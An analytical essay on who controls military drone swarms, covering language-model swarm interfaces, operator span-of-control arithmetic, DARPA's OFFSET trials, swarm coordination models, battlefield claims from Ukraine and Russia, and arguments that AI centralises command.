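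Several people told Bloomberg that some defence officials were alarmed at the idea of putting chatbots into weapons platforms. They thought it important to confine generative AI to translation and not let it influence the drones' behaviour. OpenAI said it would ensure that any use followed its policies. Those policies are harder to enforce with an open-source model, because a contractor can run its own copy without going through OpenAI's servers.

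The offices behind the challenge have also changed. Around the end of June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed DIU and DAWG under a new office for unmanned systems that reports directly to Deputy Secretary Feinberg. On 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Owen West, who directs DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, will lead Project Agincourt, an interim effort to prepare for the command. Hegseth said that Agincourt would move purchasing decisions and money closer to frontline units. The Pentagon has centralised its oversight of who builds these systems and promised to decentralise some of the buying, but these changes don't settle who will direct a swarm in the field.

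According to the department's 19 November update, evaluators looked for software that could grow with the fleet, work with any vehicle, and let operators assign tasks and understand what the machines were doing. Live testing of the entries also covered operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov. Newsroom America's account of the update does not include company names, the number of vehicles per operator or error rates. The department has promised to publish results when the challenge ends, which should have happened during the summer on the reported six-month schedule.

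### Language models as swarm interfaces

Academic tests give some idea of the difficulties the competitors face. Iannoli and colleagues at the University of Bologna gave six language models plain-language missions for ten simulated drones. No person intervened after a mission began. Each model attempted four missions, ten times each, in good weather and from the same starting position.

In the first mission, the drones had to cover a rectangle using the grid planner. In the second, the model had to plan the coverage without it. The third required the drones to form a star, five metres apart. The researchers gave each drone a distant place in the star so that their paths were likely to cross. In the fourth, drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to switch on irrigation if the soil was too dry or the air too hot.

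The four models that did best overall had these success rates in the tests by Iannoli and colleagues:

| Model | Coverage with planner | Coverage without planner (easier standard) | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen3 8B, mostly failed. Each mission had ten runs, so the difference between 50 and 60 percent is a single flight.

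Many failures involved simple steps. In the first mission, GPT often got the drones to the right places but then failed to land them all and switch off the motors. In the irrigation mission, GPT and DeepSeek collected every reading in 90 percent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 percent, although the decision required only two averages and two comparisons. GPT tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to skip watering that was needed.

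Iannoli and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models still struggle with even simple swarm tasks unless other software supports them, and that planning tools and "guardrails" help substantially. The guardrails are short written prompts that the control program inserts when something looks wrong, such as a model trying to end the mission with a drone still in the air.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it unevenly. With the planner, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and switch off. Without the planner, a run counted as a success if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle, with no collisions. GPT's rise from 20 to 100 percent therefore doesn't show that it covered the area better without the planner. Grok's drop from 70 percent to zero is much stronger evidence, because it failed even by the easier standard. The researchers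 report no comparison with and without guardrails, so their view of guardrails rests on experience during development.

Stronger models have appeared since, and half of the six models were small or built for speed. Ramos Silva and Burke got much better results from a different set-up that mainly involved commanding individual aircraft. In over 1,000 simulated flights, eight of 11 models completed at least 90 percent of six flying missions. Models from five companies also flew real quadcopters on a mission they hadn't seen before, and succeeded in all ten attempts. No aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 simulated trials of the geofence.

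Language models did worse on longer missions. A fixed script completed a 37.8-minute mission despite losing its connection for four minutes, but when language models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. The server that passed messages between model and drone was partly at fault. It tracked the current leg of the flight but reported on it as if it were the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that records the mission should be the one to report on it.

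This is the same problem as "north slope complete", except that a program is the reader. In both studies, much of the reliability came from conventional software around the language model. That software planned the geometry, checked the drones' state and refused forbidden commands. As tests of a combat orchestrator, the studies leave out nearly everything an enemy would do, such as jamming the radio or shooting drones down. They also measure whether the software completes a mission, not whether an operator could have followed what it was doing.

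### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise at an acceptable standard the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls too low. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The formula is

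fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs six seconds of attention. While it searches, the operator can attend to ten others, so she can supervise 11. Now suppose that each interaction also includes 14 seconds of waiting, perhaps because the video loads slowly or she has to remember what the drone was doing. Each interaction then takes 20 seconds, and the fan-out drops to four. She can no longer supervise seven of the 11 drones, even though they can still search alone for just as long. An orchestrator that took 14 seconds to answer each spoken instruction would alone cause this drop if she had to wait for the answer.

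Even 11 is optimistic, because it leaves the operator no time to think about the search as a whole. Eleven drones at six seconds each take 66 seconds, and by then the first drone needs her again. If two drones need help at the same moment, one has to wait, which delays those behind it. The formula also assumes that the robots are alike, so it fits a mixed fleet less well.

Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research that found one person could command eight to 12 robots at once, depending on the conditions. Without software for planning routes and avoiding obstacles, people couldn't supervise more than a few aircraft. Some tasks are harder because the robots depend on one another. If two robots push a box from its corners, the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. In such tasks, the operator's work can grow faster than the number of robots.

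An operator who supervised 174 vehicles one by one, spending six seconds on each, would need vehicles that could work alone for 17 minutes. Commanding groups is easier. If she can manage 11 groups of 16 drones, she directs 176. This works only if each group behaves as one unit. When a single drone gets stuck or finds something odd, she has to deal with it individually, and the time this takes again limits how many she can supervise.

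One operator cannot direct large numbers of machines if she must approve every action. If 100 drones each propose one action and she spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 33 minutes, and some drones may wait half an hour. She could approve all 100 together in 20 seconds, but that leaves a fifth of a second per action. The practical alternative is to approve the goal and its limits in advance and review only exceptions, though it is then unclear whether she still decides anything about the other actions.

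None of this arithmetic includes the time an operator spends understanding the system. The simplest version of fan-out counts only the seconds she spends dealing with each robot, but Donovan said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

### OFFSET's 174 vehicles and five roles

DARPA tried to overcome these limits outdoors in its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Taranta and colleagues, working for the defence company Northrop Grumman, built a fleet of more than 250 small aircraft and ground vehicles. They tested it over four years in mock urban battles at five military ranges. At the last event, in November 2021, one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. In an earlier project under the same programme manager, two people had controlled 50 aircraft.

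The user called up tactics by drawing gestures on a digital map, and the software assigned the vehicles. DARPA required the system to support 250 vehicles at once. The team never reached that number at an official event, and says that logistics, not technology, prevented it. It did have a lot of trouble with communications. Its first network used ordinary Wi-Fi access points and had large dead zones among the concrete buildings, so the team switched to radios that let vehicles pass messages to one another.

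One person gave the instructions, but running the swarm took a larger team. It settled into five roles, each of which was about as much as one person could handle without overload:

- The swarm commander set the objectives and the plan, and changed the plan as the mission went on.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and reported what the swarm found.
- The swarm health engineer watched the network and the individual vehicles, and fixed faults remotely.
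- The field operations officer handled launching, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support staff collected the vehicles and got them ready to go again.

The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person counts only the operator. If the whole team had 20 people (a number chosen for illustration), the ratio would be about nine vehicles per person. The operator could also ask the health engineer to command individual vehicles or look into errors, so a colleague handled some of the interruptions that limit how many vehicles one person can direct.

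Taranta and colleagues think the need for field support will shrink as the technology matures. They attribute the field officer's role to short battery life, the safety rules for large tests and the way the events were organised. They treat the health engineer's role as one that a military engineering specialist would fill, which suggests that somebody would still have to deal with faulty machines.

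The roles also separate command from control. The swarm commander decided what the swarm was for, and the operator directed it through the software. Taranta and colleagues compare the commander to a platoon or company leader, a fairly junior officer. This design gives one person control over many machines without moving that control up the hierarchy, although the same software could presumably run at a higher headquarters.

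OFFSET showed that one person's instructions can reach 174 real vehicles outdoors, which simulations can't establish. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because the builders ran the system themselves, with technicians at hand and safety staff on the range. The vehicle count also doesn't show how well the operator understood what the vehicles were doing, or how many she could have managed under fire. Taranta and colleagues suggest that a span of control above 150 may raise a unit's effectiveness "by several orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold gain. Counting vehicles can't establish such a gain, because drones watching an empty street count toward the span of control even if they add little to the unit's effectiveness.

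### What happens when the swarm changes size

An operator's workload also depends on what she was doing a moment ago. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They note that too little work can also be a problem because it may dull attention, citing Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023). The number of machines in a real swarm changes as some fail and others join.

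The researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. The drones came in four colours, and partway through each clip one drone vanished. Participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from one to seven. In the first study, 16 people watched between four and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched between eight and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

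After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to report a workload equal to or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to report an equal or higher workload, as if some of the earlier strain had stayed with them. One participant said that a drop gave their brain "a second to relax after trying so hard". Accuracy hardly changed after small changes in number, but it fell after increases of eight or more drones and improved after decreases of that size.

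With the larger jumps, the differences in workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset and suggest that designers could sometimes use a big change deliberately to clear leftover strain. The data support this only weakly. They had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but it moved less. The differences may have disappeared because of a reset, or 18 participants may have been too few to detect them. Several participants described large jumps as surprising or stressful, which fits the idea of a shock but doesn't show that they recovered from earlier strain.

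Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only monitoring, and that software can do much of it. For example, a computer can usually flag a missing drone. They also acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their study is useful mainly as a warning that no single number describes what an operator can handle, because monitoring 12 drones may feel different after monitoring 10 than after monitoring 14.

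The study can't show how this works in combat, because when a drone was lost, participants only had to name a colour and move on to the next clip. In combat, a swarm may lose several aircraft at once, and the operator has to choose which part of the mission to abandon.

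## Where coordination happens inside a swarm

When one of 40 search drones crashes, the operator may have to decide which valley matters most, but she shouldn't have to work out which neighbouring drone covers the gap, because the swarm's software does that. The software may run on one computer that directs every drone, or on all the drones together. This choice affects how the swarm fails and how much of its behaviour a person can predict.

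### What counts as a swarm

The members of a swarm adjust to one another. UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives a working definition of a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. The drone analyst Kallenborn considers drones part of one swarm if they share an objective and autonomously exchange information that affects what they do, even if they are miles apart. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others require at least 40.

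The difference between a swarm and many drones flown at once shows when one drone disappears. In a swarm, some of the others would change course to fill the gap. If 100 drones take off together on fixed routes and one crashes, the other 99 carry on as before and leave the gap.

Programmed light shows fail this test. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, and an external computer commanded each one. The year before, a Chinese company had flown 1,108 drones that could reportedly land themselves when they fell out of step, but they would have been reacting to their own errors rather than to their neighbours.

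UNIDIR warns that it is difficult to tell a swarm from a large group of separate drones without knowing the algorithms. Drones that follow their own routes still react to each other a little if they avoid collisions, and a well-timed plan can look like cooperation.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, define a swarm more strictly, as drones that keep a shared picture of events and decide jointly, with no central controller. This excludes drones that follow a leader, or 100 drones operated by one person. Bates and Quick wrote that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. Bates runs a start-up that sells software for such systems, so she has a commercial interest in this definition, though it could still be right. The looser definition is more useful for studying who controls a swarm, because the strict one rules out anyone inside it being in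 charge.

### Four ways to coordinate

In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre (2014) argued that armed forces that work out how to command swarms will have a significant advantage. His article *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) described four models of swarm command, from the most to the least centralised. The sergeant's 40 search drones could use any of them.

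With a central planner, every drone sends its position, battery level and findings to one computer, which gives each drone its own task. UNIDIR compares this to air traffic control. Sending the data to the centre and the instructions back takes a lot of bandwidth, but the operator can look at the whole plan before it starts, which makes this the easiest model to predict.

If one drone loses its link to the planner, it has only its last instruction and whatever fallback its designers gave it. If the planner fails, all the drones have this problem. Designers can arrange for a successor, such as the drone with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, as long as it can do the job. But if a ridge cuts the planner off from half the drones, that half may switch to a successor while the original planner is still working, and the two planners may send drones to the same gully.

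A hierarchy puts leaders between the operator and the other drones. Each valley could have one leader and nine followers. The leaders summarise their followers' reports, so the sergeant's link carries four streams of reports instead of 40. If a leader crashes, its nine followers lose their direction, but the groups in the other three valleys are unaffected. The sergeant can predict which group will search which valley, but not each drone's route. Instructions take longer to arrive as the groups grow, and one expert told UNIDIR that this model works best in small groups.

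The drones can also reach agreement among themselves by voting or holding an auction. In an auction, they bid for tasks according to, say, their distance and battery level. They exchange bids instead of full sensor data, so Scharre thinks this suits swarms with little bandwidth. But every drone has to learn the result. Connecting every pair of 40 drones directly would require 780 links (40 × 39 / 2), so a practical system would pass messages through neighbours, which takes time.

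When a drone is lost, the others can auction its task again. If a link fails during the auction, two drones may each register as the winner, or the task may go unassigned. A person who knows the bidding rule can explain the result afterwards but usually can't predict it, because it depends on where every drone is at that moment.

Finally, coordination can emerge from local rules, as it does in a flock of birds. Each drone might keep 50 metres from its nearest neighbour and move towards ground it hasn't seen any drone search. If the drones can observe each other, they don't need to send messages, so an enemy can't disrupt their coordination by jamming their radios. The swarm also has no leader whose loss would disrupt coordination.

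The disadvantage is that the behaviour of the whole group becomes extremely difficult to foresee, UNIDIR reports, even though engineers know what each drone can do. The sergeant couldn't say which drone, if any, would be over the western ridge at four o'clock.

When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from military aircraft, the Air Force asked for a flight plan for each drone. But the drones chose their paths in the air, so planners had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace. Other pilots can use the box to stay clear of the swarm, but no one can use it to predict what the drones will do inside.

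Designers can narrow the possibilities further by giving each drone a library of set behaviours, which UNIDIR compares to an army's standing procedures. This helps only in situations the library covers.

Machine learning can make the problem worse. Wood and colleagues point out that programs can learn to cooperate by playing huge numbers of simulated games, and that people may not be able to follow how they cooperate, either as it happens or in a later review. They also worry about what an armed drone does when it loses contact with its swarm or its leader. A drone given a rule for this before launch may follow it long after the situation has changed.

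### Two drones and two search areas

A small example shows what a central planner can gain. Two drones have to search two areas, one each, and their flying times differ:

| | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Drone B | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

A simple rule is to assign the pair with the shortest flight first. That sends A to X, which takes one minute, and leaves B with Y, which takes six, for a total of seven minutes. A planner with all four flight times can compare this with the only alternative, sending A to Y and B to X. Each of those flights takes two minutes, so the total is four, and both searches begin within two minutes instead of six. A's flight is one minute longer than under the simple rule, but B's is four minutes shorter.

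The planner needs all four flying times to find this plan. With 40 drones and 40 areas, it would need 1,600, and they would change as the drones moved and the wind shifted. The calculation is fairly easy, because standard methods find the best set of pairings without trying every combination. Getting current flying times to the planner and instructions back to the drones is harder. If the instruction reaches A but not B, A leaves for Y and neither drone searches X. If the planner fails before it sends anything, both drones may wait for orders, although either could have reached X within two minutes.

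The drones can find the four-minute plan without a central planner if they use a better rule than the one that produced the seven-minute plan. Suppose each drone bids for the area it prefers, and its bid is the time it would lose by going to the other. Both prefer X, but A would lose one minute by going to Y and B would lose four. Once they exchange these two numbers, B wins X and A goes to Y, which is the best plan.

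Larger groups may need many rounds of bidding, and the situation may change before they finish. If the drones can't communicate at all, A and B both fly towards X. When B detects that A is already there, it flies on to Y. This wastes time, but both areas still get searched.

### Swarms that change their structure

Since each model has weaknesses, a swarm might do better by switching between them. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) tested this at the University of Southampton with 25 simulated robots in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*. The robots watched a square 100 metres on each side for events, most of which occurred near the middle. An event needed 200 seconds of observation by one robot, or less if several robots shared the work.

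In the decentralised system, robots wandered at random, went to events they noticed and told nearby robots about them. In the hierarchical system, a robot that found enough events around it stopped and became a leader. Other robots joined it as followers, and once a minute the leader could move the least useful follower. The hybrid system used the same hierarchy, but a robot had to find more events before it became a leader, and it dealt with events alone until then.

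| System | Median wait before a robot observed an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.9 |

The hybrid had a 22 percent shorter wait than the hierarchy and sent about 13 percent fewer messages. The paper's abstract instead reports a 19.2 percent improvement over a centralised system and 23.1 percent fewer messages. But 19.2 percent is the hierarchy's improvement over the decentralised system, and 23.1 percent doesn't match any comparison of the message rates in the table. The hybrid did best on both measures, but the detailed results are a better source than the abstract for the size of its lead.

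Kelly and colleagues attribute the lead to patience. In the hierarchical system, early leaders settled in poor places before they had found where most events were, and correcting this took time. The hierarchy also had to keep adjusting to be useful. When the researchers stopped leaders in the hybrid system from moving their followers, the wait rose to 45.9 seconds, longer than with no leaders at all.

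This is an early result from one kind of task. The "centralised" system in the comparison used self-appointed leaders, so the study doesn't show that a hybrid performs better than a single planner. The simulation also ignored collisions, and the researchers left the effects of poor communications for later work. Fewer messages probably meant less work for the operator, but a leader's summary can omit a report the operator needs.

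A later simulation is less informative than it looks. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should choose a swarm's structure during disaster relief. Their simulated swarm stopped growing at 14 drones under central control and at 44 under a hierarchy. It reached 126 when drones communicated only with their neighbours, and the same number when the swarm could switch between structures.

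These limits follow almost entirely from the researchers' assumptions about energy use. Each drone starts with 700 units of energy. In a swarm of N drones, each one uses 10 + 5N units per step under central control, 10 + 3√N under a hierarchy, and 11 if it communicates only with neighbours. Two drones join at every step, so the swarm stops growing when N equals twice the number of steps a battery lasts, or 1,400 divided by the energy each drone uses per step. That gives about 16, 46 and 127 drones respectively, close to the published limits. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if central control used this much energy, but it doesn't test whether it does.

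### Swarms in Ukraine and China

The most detailed public claim about swarms in combat comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the main passage. A common operation uses one reconnaissance drone and two armed ones. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage, and the drones decide which of them attacks and when. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive said the company had tested it with 25.

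The company also says the drones adapt when one runs low on battery (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). If they do, they are a swarm by UNIDIR's definition. Bates and Quick might disagree, since the armed drones follow a route that the reconnaissance drone maps.

All of this comes from the company and an officer who uses its product. The many news sites that carried the story relayed the same newspaper report, so they don't independently confirm it. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* mentions more than 10,000 missions without citing a source. A mission count also can't show how often the drones coordinated successfully, or what they did after losing one of the group.

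A year later, the commentary *Drone Swarms* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military site Militarnyi, credited Swarmer's system with elements of real swarm behaviour but noted that its combat use remained small. It judged that neither side had achieved swarm warfare at scale. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed attack drones in a single raid, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves after losses.

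Russian media have made larger claims. Life.ru's *Перегрузка ПВО на 400%* ("Air defences overloaded by 400%") repeats a claim that swarms of 20 to 30 drones overwhelmed Ukrainian defences in February 2026. Without independent evidence, this is weak evidence that Russia has large swarms.

Drones can have large effects without forming a swarm. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia. Militarnyi attributes the operation's success to 18 months of human planning and says the drones did not operate as a collective.

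Ukraine is also expanding systems that let one person fly several drones, which is easily confused with swarming. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that avoid collisions. The operator can switch between drones with a click and flies them by hand in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by using the system, but it doesn't describe any coordination between the drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that another unit has put a whole raid under a single operator to save manpower. Having one operator for five aircraft doesn't by itself show whether the aircraft adjust to each other.

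People still make the final decision to strike a target even where Ukrainian drones have more autonomy, according to Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* ("Total drone war"), which relays a Business Insider report. Experts cited there think much of what companies call autonomy is closer to advanced automation.

The same caution applies to Chinese demonstrations. After the 2017 light show, Chinese media quoted military experts who suggested the technique might be built into weapon systems, but 1,108 drones flying in formation are poor evidence of a military swarm. Bates and Quick do consider China especially active in research on machines that coordinate wirelessly without a central controller.

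A demonstration in which one Chinese soldier directed 100 drones would show that the drones needed few people, but not where the coordination happened. The soldier might have given a goal to drones that divided the work among themselves, or he might have started 100 stored flight plans. To tell which, observers would need to see how the swarm responded when several drones failed or the link to the soldier was lost.

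### Central goals and shared coordination

Armed forces can set a swarm's goals centrally and still let the vehicles coordinate among themselves. Scharre describes this as centralised intent with decentralised execution. In UNIDIR's example, a person chooses a target and authorises the whole swarm to attack it, and the swarm determines which members will attack.

The sergeant can do the same by setting the valleys and the deadline and letting the drones bid for areas. The auction would run the same way under a general, so a swarm's internal structure doesn't show how senior the person in charge is.

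In the reverse arrangement, four lieutenants could each choose the goal for their own valley while one central planner assigned all 40 drones. If two lieutenants wanted the same drones, the planner's rules would decide who got them.

UNIDIR suggests that a swarm, once launched, could be said to exercise tactical control over its own members, meaning the detailed direction of their movements. The swarm doesn't have command, but it decides more when its goal is broader. If the sergeant says "search the northern valley", the drones choose their routes. If she says "find the crew", the same drones running the same software may also choose which valleys to search and when to give up on one.

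## The argument that AI centralises control

A swarm that divides up its own work doesn't need a junior officer to tell each vehicle where to go. One view is that the officer's share of control will then pass to someone more senior. The argument for this combines claims from different writers and has four steps:

1. Armies have layers of command because one person can direct only a few subordinates.
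2. AI can coordinate hundreds or thousands of units, so this limit no longer applies.
3. Senior leaders can now watch events at the front as they happen, and they have reasons to intervene.
4. Machines carry out instructions without the discretion that junior officers use.

If all four are true, control moves upward and the middle layers of an army shrink.

Scharre makes the claims about span of control in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. He notes that few sports put more than a dozen players on the field, and that military squads generally have seven to 14 members. He attributes the similarity to the limits of human cognition. A hundred players would need smaller units with their own leaders. He argues that AI systems don't have this limit, so they wouldn't need an army's hierarchy of squads, platoons and companies, which might even get in their way.

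The claim about senior leaders comes from Simonetti and Tripodi. They use a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients himself, decides and acts. They expect machines to speed up every step except the decision, which people will still make, but at a higher level of command. Writers rarely state the claim about obedience, but Simonetti and Tripodi rely on it when they compare a future commander to a chess player, whose pieces can't refuse a move.

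Scharre expects people to set a swarm's goals and supervise it, but to hand over the execution to AI. He also thinks swarming across a whole battlefield is probably decades away, if it comes at all. The argument that AI centralises control is based on his premises, but he doesn't conclude that control moves upward.

### Where the supervisors' work goes

The earlier arithmetic for 1,024 soldiers also works for 1,024 vehicles, and it shows which layers lose their posts:

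| Span of control | Supervisors in each layer, from the bottom | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256, 64, 16, 4, 1 | 341 |
| 32 | 32, 1 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

Widening the span from four to 32 removes 308 supervisors. The bottom layer loses 224 of its 256 posts, and the three middle layers lose all 84 of theirs. So if AI widens the span this much, and span is the only reason for having layers, the middle layers disappear.

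But the arithmetic doesn't show who takes over the decisions that the middle layers used to make. Suppose one of the 64 supervisors in the second layer used to decide which of two groups of vehicles crossed a bridge first. Once her post is gone, the commander could decide, the supervisors at the bottom could agree between themselves, or the software could apply a rule. Each supervisor left at the bottom also directs 32 vehicles instead of four, so the most junior people have gained control too. With a span of 1,024, one person of any rank could direct all the vehicles.

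### What else the layers do

Layers of command also have uses that don't depend on span of control. They assign responsibility, so if a vehicle drives into a crowded market, an investigator can find out who was in charge of it. They also train leaders. In the army with a span of four, an officer rising to the top directs four vehicles, then 16, 64, 256 and finally 1,024. In the army with a span of 32, she goes from 32 vehicles to 1,024 in a single promotion.

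Layers of command also help an army survive the loss of leaders. If the top commander dies, the taller army has four possible successors who have each run a quarter of the force, while the flatter army has 32 who have each run at most about 3 percent of it.

The best reply is that an army can keep these posts and still take away their control. A captain could go on signing for equipment, disciplining soldiers and standing by to replace the major, while headquarters directed the swarm. Simonetti and Tripodi think something similar might happen higher up, where the operational level, which links strategy to individual battles, might survive but be bypassed by the levels above and below it. If so, the organisation chart could stay the same while control moved, which would make it poor evidence of who controls the force. One weakness of this reply is that a captain who never makes decisions won't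 learn much from the post, and may not be ready to take over if the major is killed.

### Whether the limit disappears

Scharre's comparison with sport is weak evidence of how much the mind can manage, because the size of the pitch also limits the size of a football team, and the size of the vehicle often limits the size of a squad. One person would struggle to steer a hundred drones by hand, and software can do it. It is less clear whether steering was what used up the commander's attention.

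*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that today's AI automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, but not judgement, which means ranking outcomes by how much people want them. A forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Similarly, a swarm might calculate that it could search the northern valley twice as fast if it left the western one, but somebody still has to decide whether that is worth the risk to a person who may be lying in the western valley.

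The article argues that as prediction gets easier, good data and judgement become more valuable, because organisations need them to use the predictions. Armies that rely more on AI will therefore also rely more on people, for example to repair systems, negotiate access to data and adapt the software to unexpected situations. This is a reason to doubt that 308 people would leave without being replaced. But the new people may not be supervisors, and a technician who cleans data for a headquarters takes no control away from it.

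Enemies also make a commander's attention scarcer. If 1 percent of the 1,024 vehicles have a problem that the software can't solve, and each problem takes a person three minutes, one commander can clear all ten in half an hour. If an enemy's new jammer raises the share to 10 percent, the commander faces 102 problems at once, which take about five hours to clear. The article predicts that enemies will cause such surges by moving the fight to places and methods that the AI hasn't trained for. The operator of DARPA's 174 vehicles was overloaded on a smaller scale, and needed a colleague to deal with the ones that had problems.

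There is some evidence from business that a wider span of control takes up a leader's time. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2012), in *Span of Control and Span of Activity*, found that chief executives with more people reporting to them spent more time with subordinates and in large meetings, and less on unplanned activities. Those who had a delegate, such as a chief operating officer, could spend less time with people inside the company. A delegate is another layer of management, so these companies had partly restored the layers that a wide span removes. However, chief executives manage people with opinions and careers, and a thousand identical drones should take less time to manage.

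The best reply is that a general can control a great deal without attending to everything. If software handles routine movement, he can ignore 1,000 vehicles and spend his morning on the 24 near a border. He can also apply his judgement to more units than before, because prediction now takes little effort. This seems right about selective interference, but it makes him depend on the software that picks out the 24. Selective interference also helps him little on a day when 102 vehicles need him. AI seems to greatly raise the number of units one general can control in routine work, but to raise it much less for the surprises that armies plan for.

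### Seeing the front and interfering with it

Simonetti and Tripodi argue from history and doctrine. They contrast the German 7th Panzer Division, which invaded France in 1940, with the US 1st Marine Division advancing into Iraq in 2003. The German division made its own decisions, and its superiors lacked the technology to direct it closely. The Marines' entire chain of command could follow their advance from afar.

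This example supports only part of the claim, because information moved upward but the Marine commander kept the right to decide. Simonetti and Tripodi say he kept his autonomy because his superiors chose to let him, although they could have used the network to control him in detail.

Their Afghan example is stronger. They report that the theatre commander often had to approve a target, even when a squad or platoon was going to carry out the operation. The authority to decide was therefore several levels above the people doing the work. But the rule didn't need AI, and they don't show that better surveillance caused it. They also mention a Western aversion to casualties, which would give a general a reason to reserve such decisions even if he could only follow operations by radio. Payne's doubt about how often senior commanders micromanage also applies here.

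Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that a president or general who gets instant recommendations from a machine may come to treat it as an oracle and stop consulting experienced staff. They think the machine might even make a leader with no experience of war feel more in command of events. This would concentrate authority by removing advisers rather than subordinates, and it wouldn't require a wide span of control.

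*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes Robert Bateman's 1996 prediction that mission command would die with the last company commander who wasn't digital. Western armies still endorse the doctrine 30 years later, though that doesn't prove they practise it. The article also cites the French Army's observation that "centralising digital tools", along with bureaucracy, can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

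According to the article, AI will encourage both centralised and decentralised command. It helps headquarters combine intelligence and plan campaigns, which favours centralisation. At the front, small programs on board vehicles and sensors let units analyse events and act without waiting for instructions. The article therefore recommends that commanders alternate between centralised and decentralised command as a campaign develops. This is sensible, but the model allows any degree of centralisation, so it doesn't predict how centralised command will become.

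Central control also needs working communications. The article suggests that cyberattacks and disrupted radio signals may make AI more useful for local initiative than for central control. If headquarters loses contact with a lieutenant, she makes her own decisions, as officers are expected to under mission command.

A drone that loses its link still has the rules it had at launch, so if headquarters wrote those rules, headquarters keeps some influence over it. This is the best reply to the point about communications, and it's a good one. But a general who can't see the drone or change its instructions isn't monitoring or directing it. He made his decision in advance, and it may no longer suit the situation.

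### Machines that do as they are told

German commanders in the Ardennes ignored their march plans in 1940, but vehicles with those plans in their software would have followed them. A general who thinks his subordinates are the main obstacle to his plans would find this the most attractive part of the argument.

A machine carries out an order as its software interprets it, and an orchestrator may fill a gap in the order without notifying anyone. A lieutenant might also fill the gap wrongly, but she can ask the general whether he meant it. Her discretion is partly a way of catching his mistakes, so replacing her with software removes that check as well as the risk that she will disobey.

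Defenders of the argument can answer that people often misread orders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* calls a mismatch between what one party wants and what another does "first and foremost a human/human problem". Software also has an advantage, because once an engineer finds and fixes a misreading, every vehicle with the update gets the correction, whereas a colonel may have to explain the same point to 16 lieutenants and then to their replacements.

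But the person who has to find the fault is often near the machine. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* retells the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for President Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. He wrote that military software became reliable because people modified it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that held computers in Vietnam.

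Parnas was writing about older software and a war that might last 90 minutes, but his point about field repairs is still a problem for the claim about obedience. An army that replaces lieutenants with software may come to rely on the discretion of technicians. It could keep the technicians at headquarters, but they would learn about faults later.

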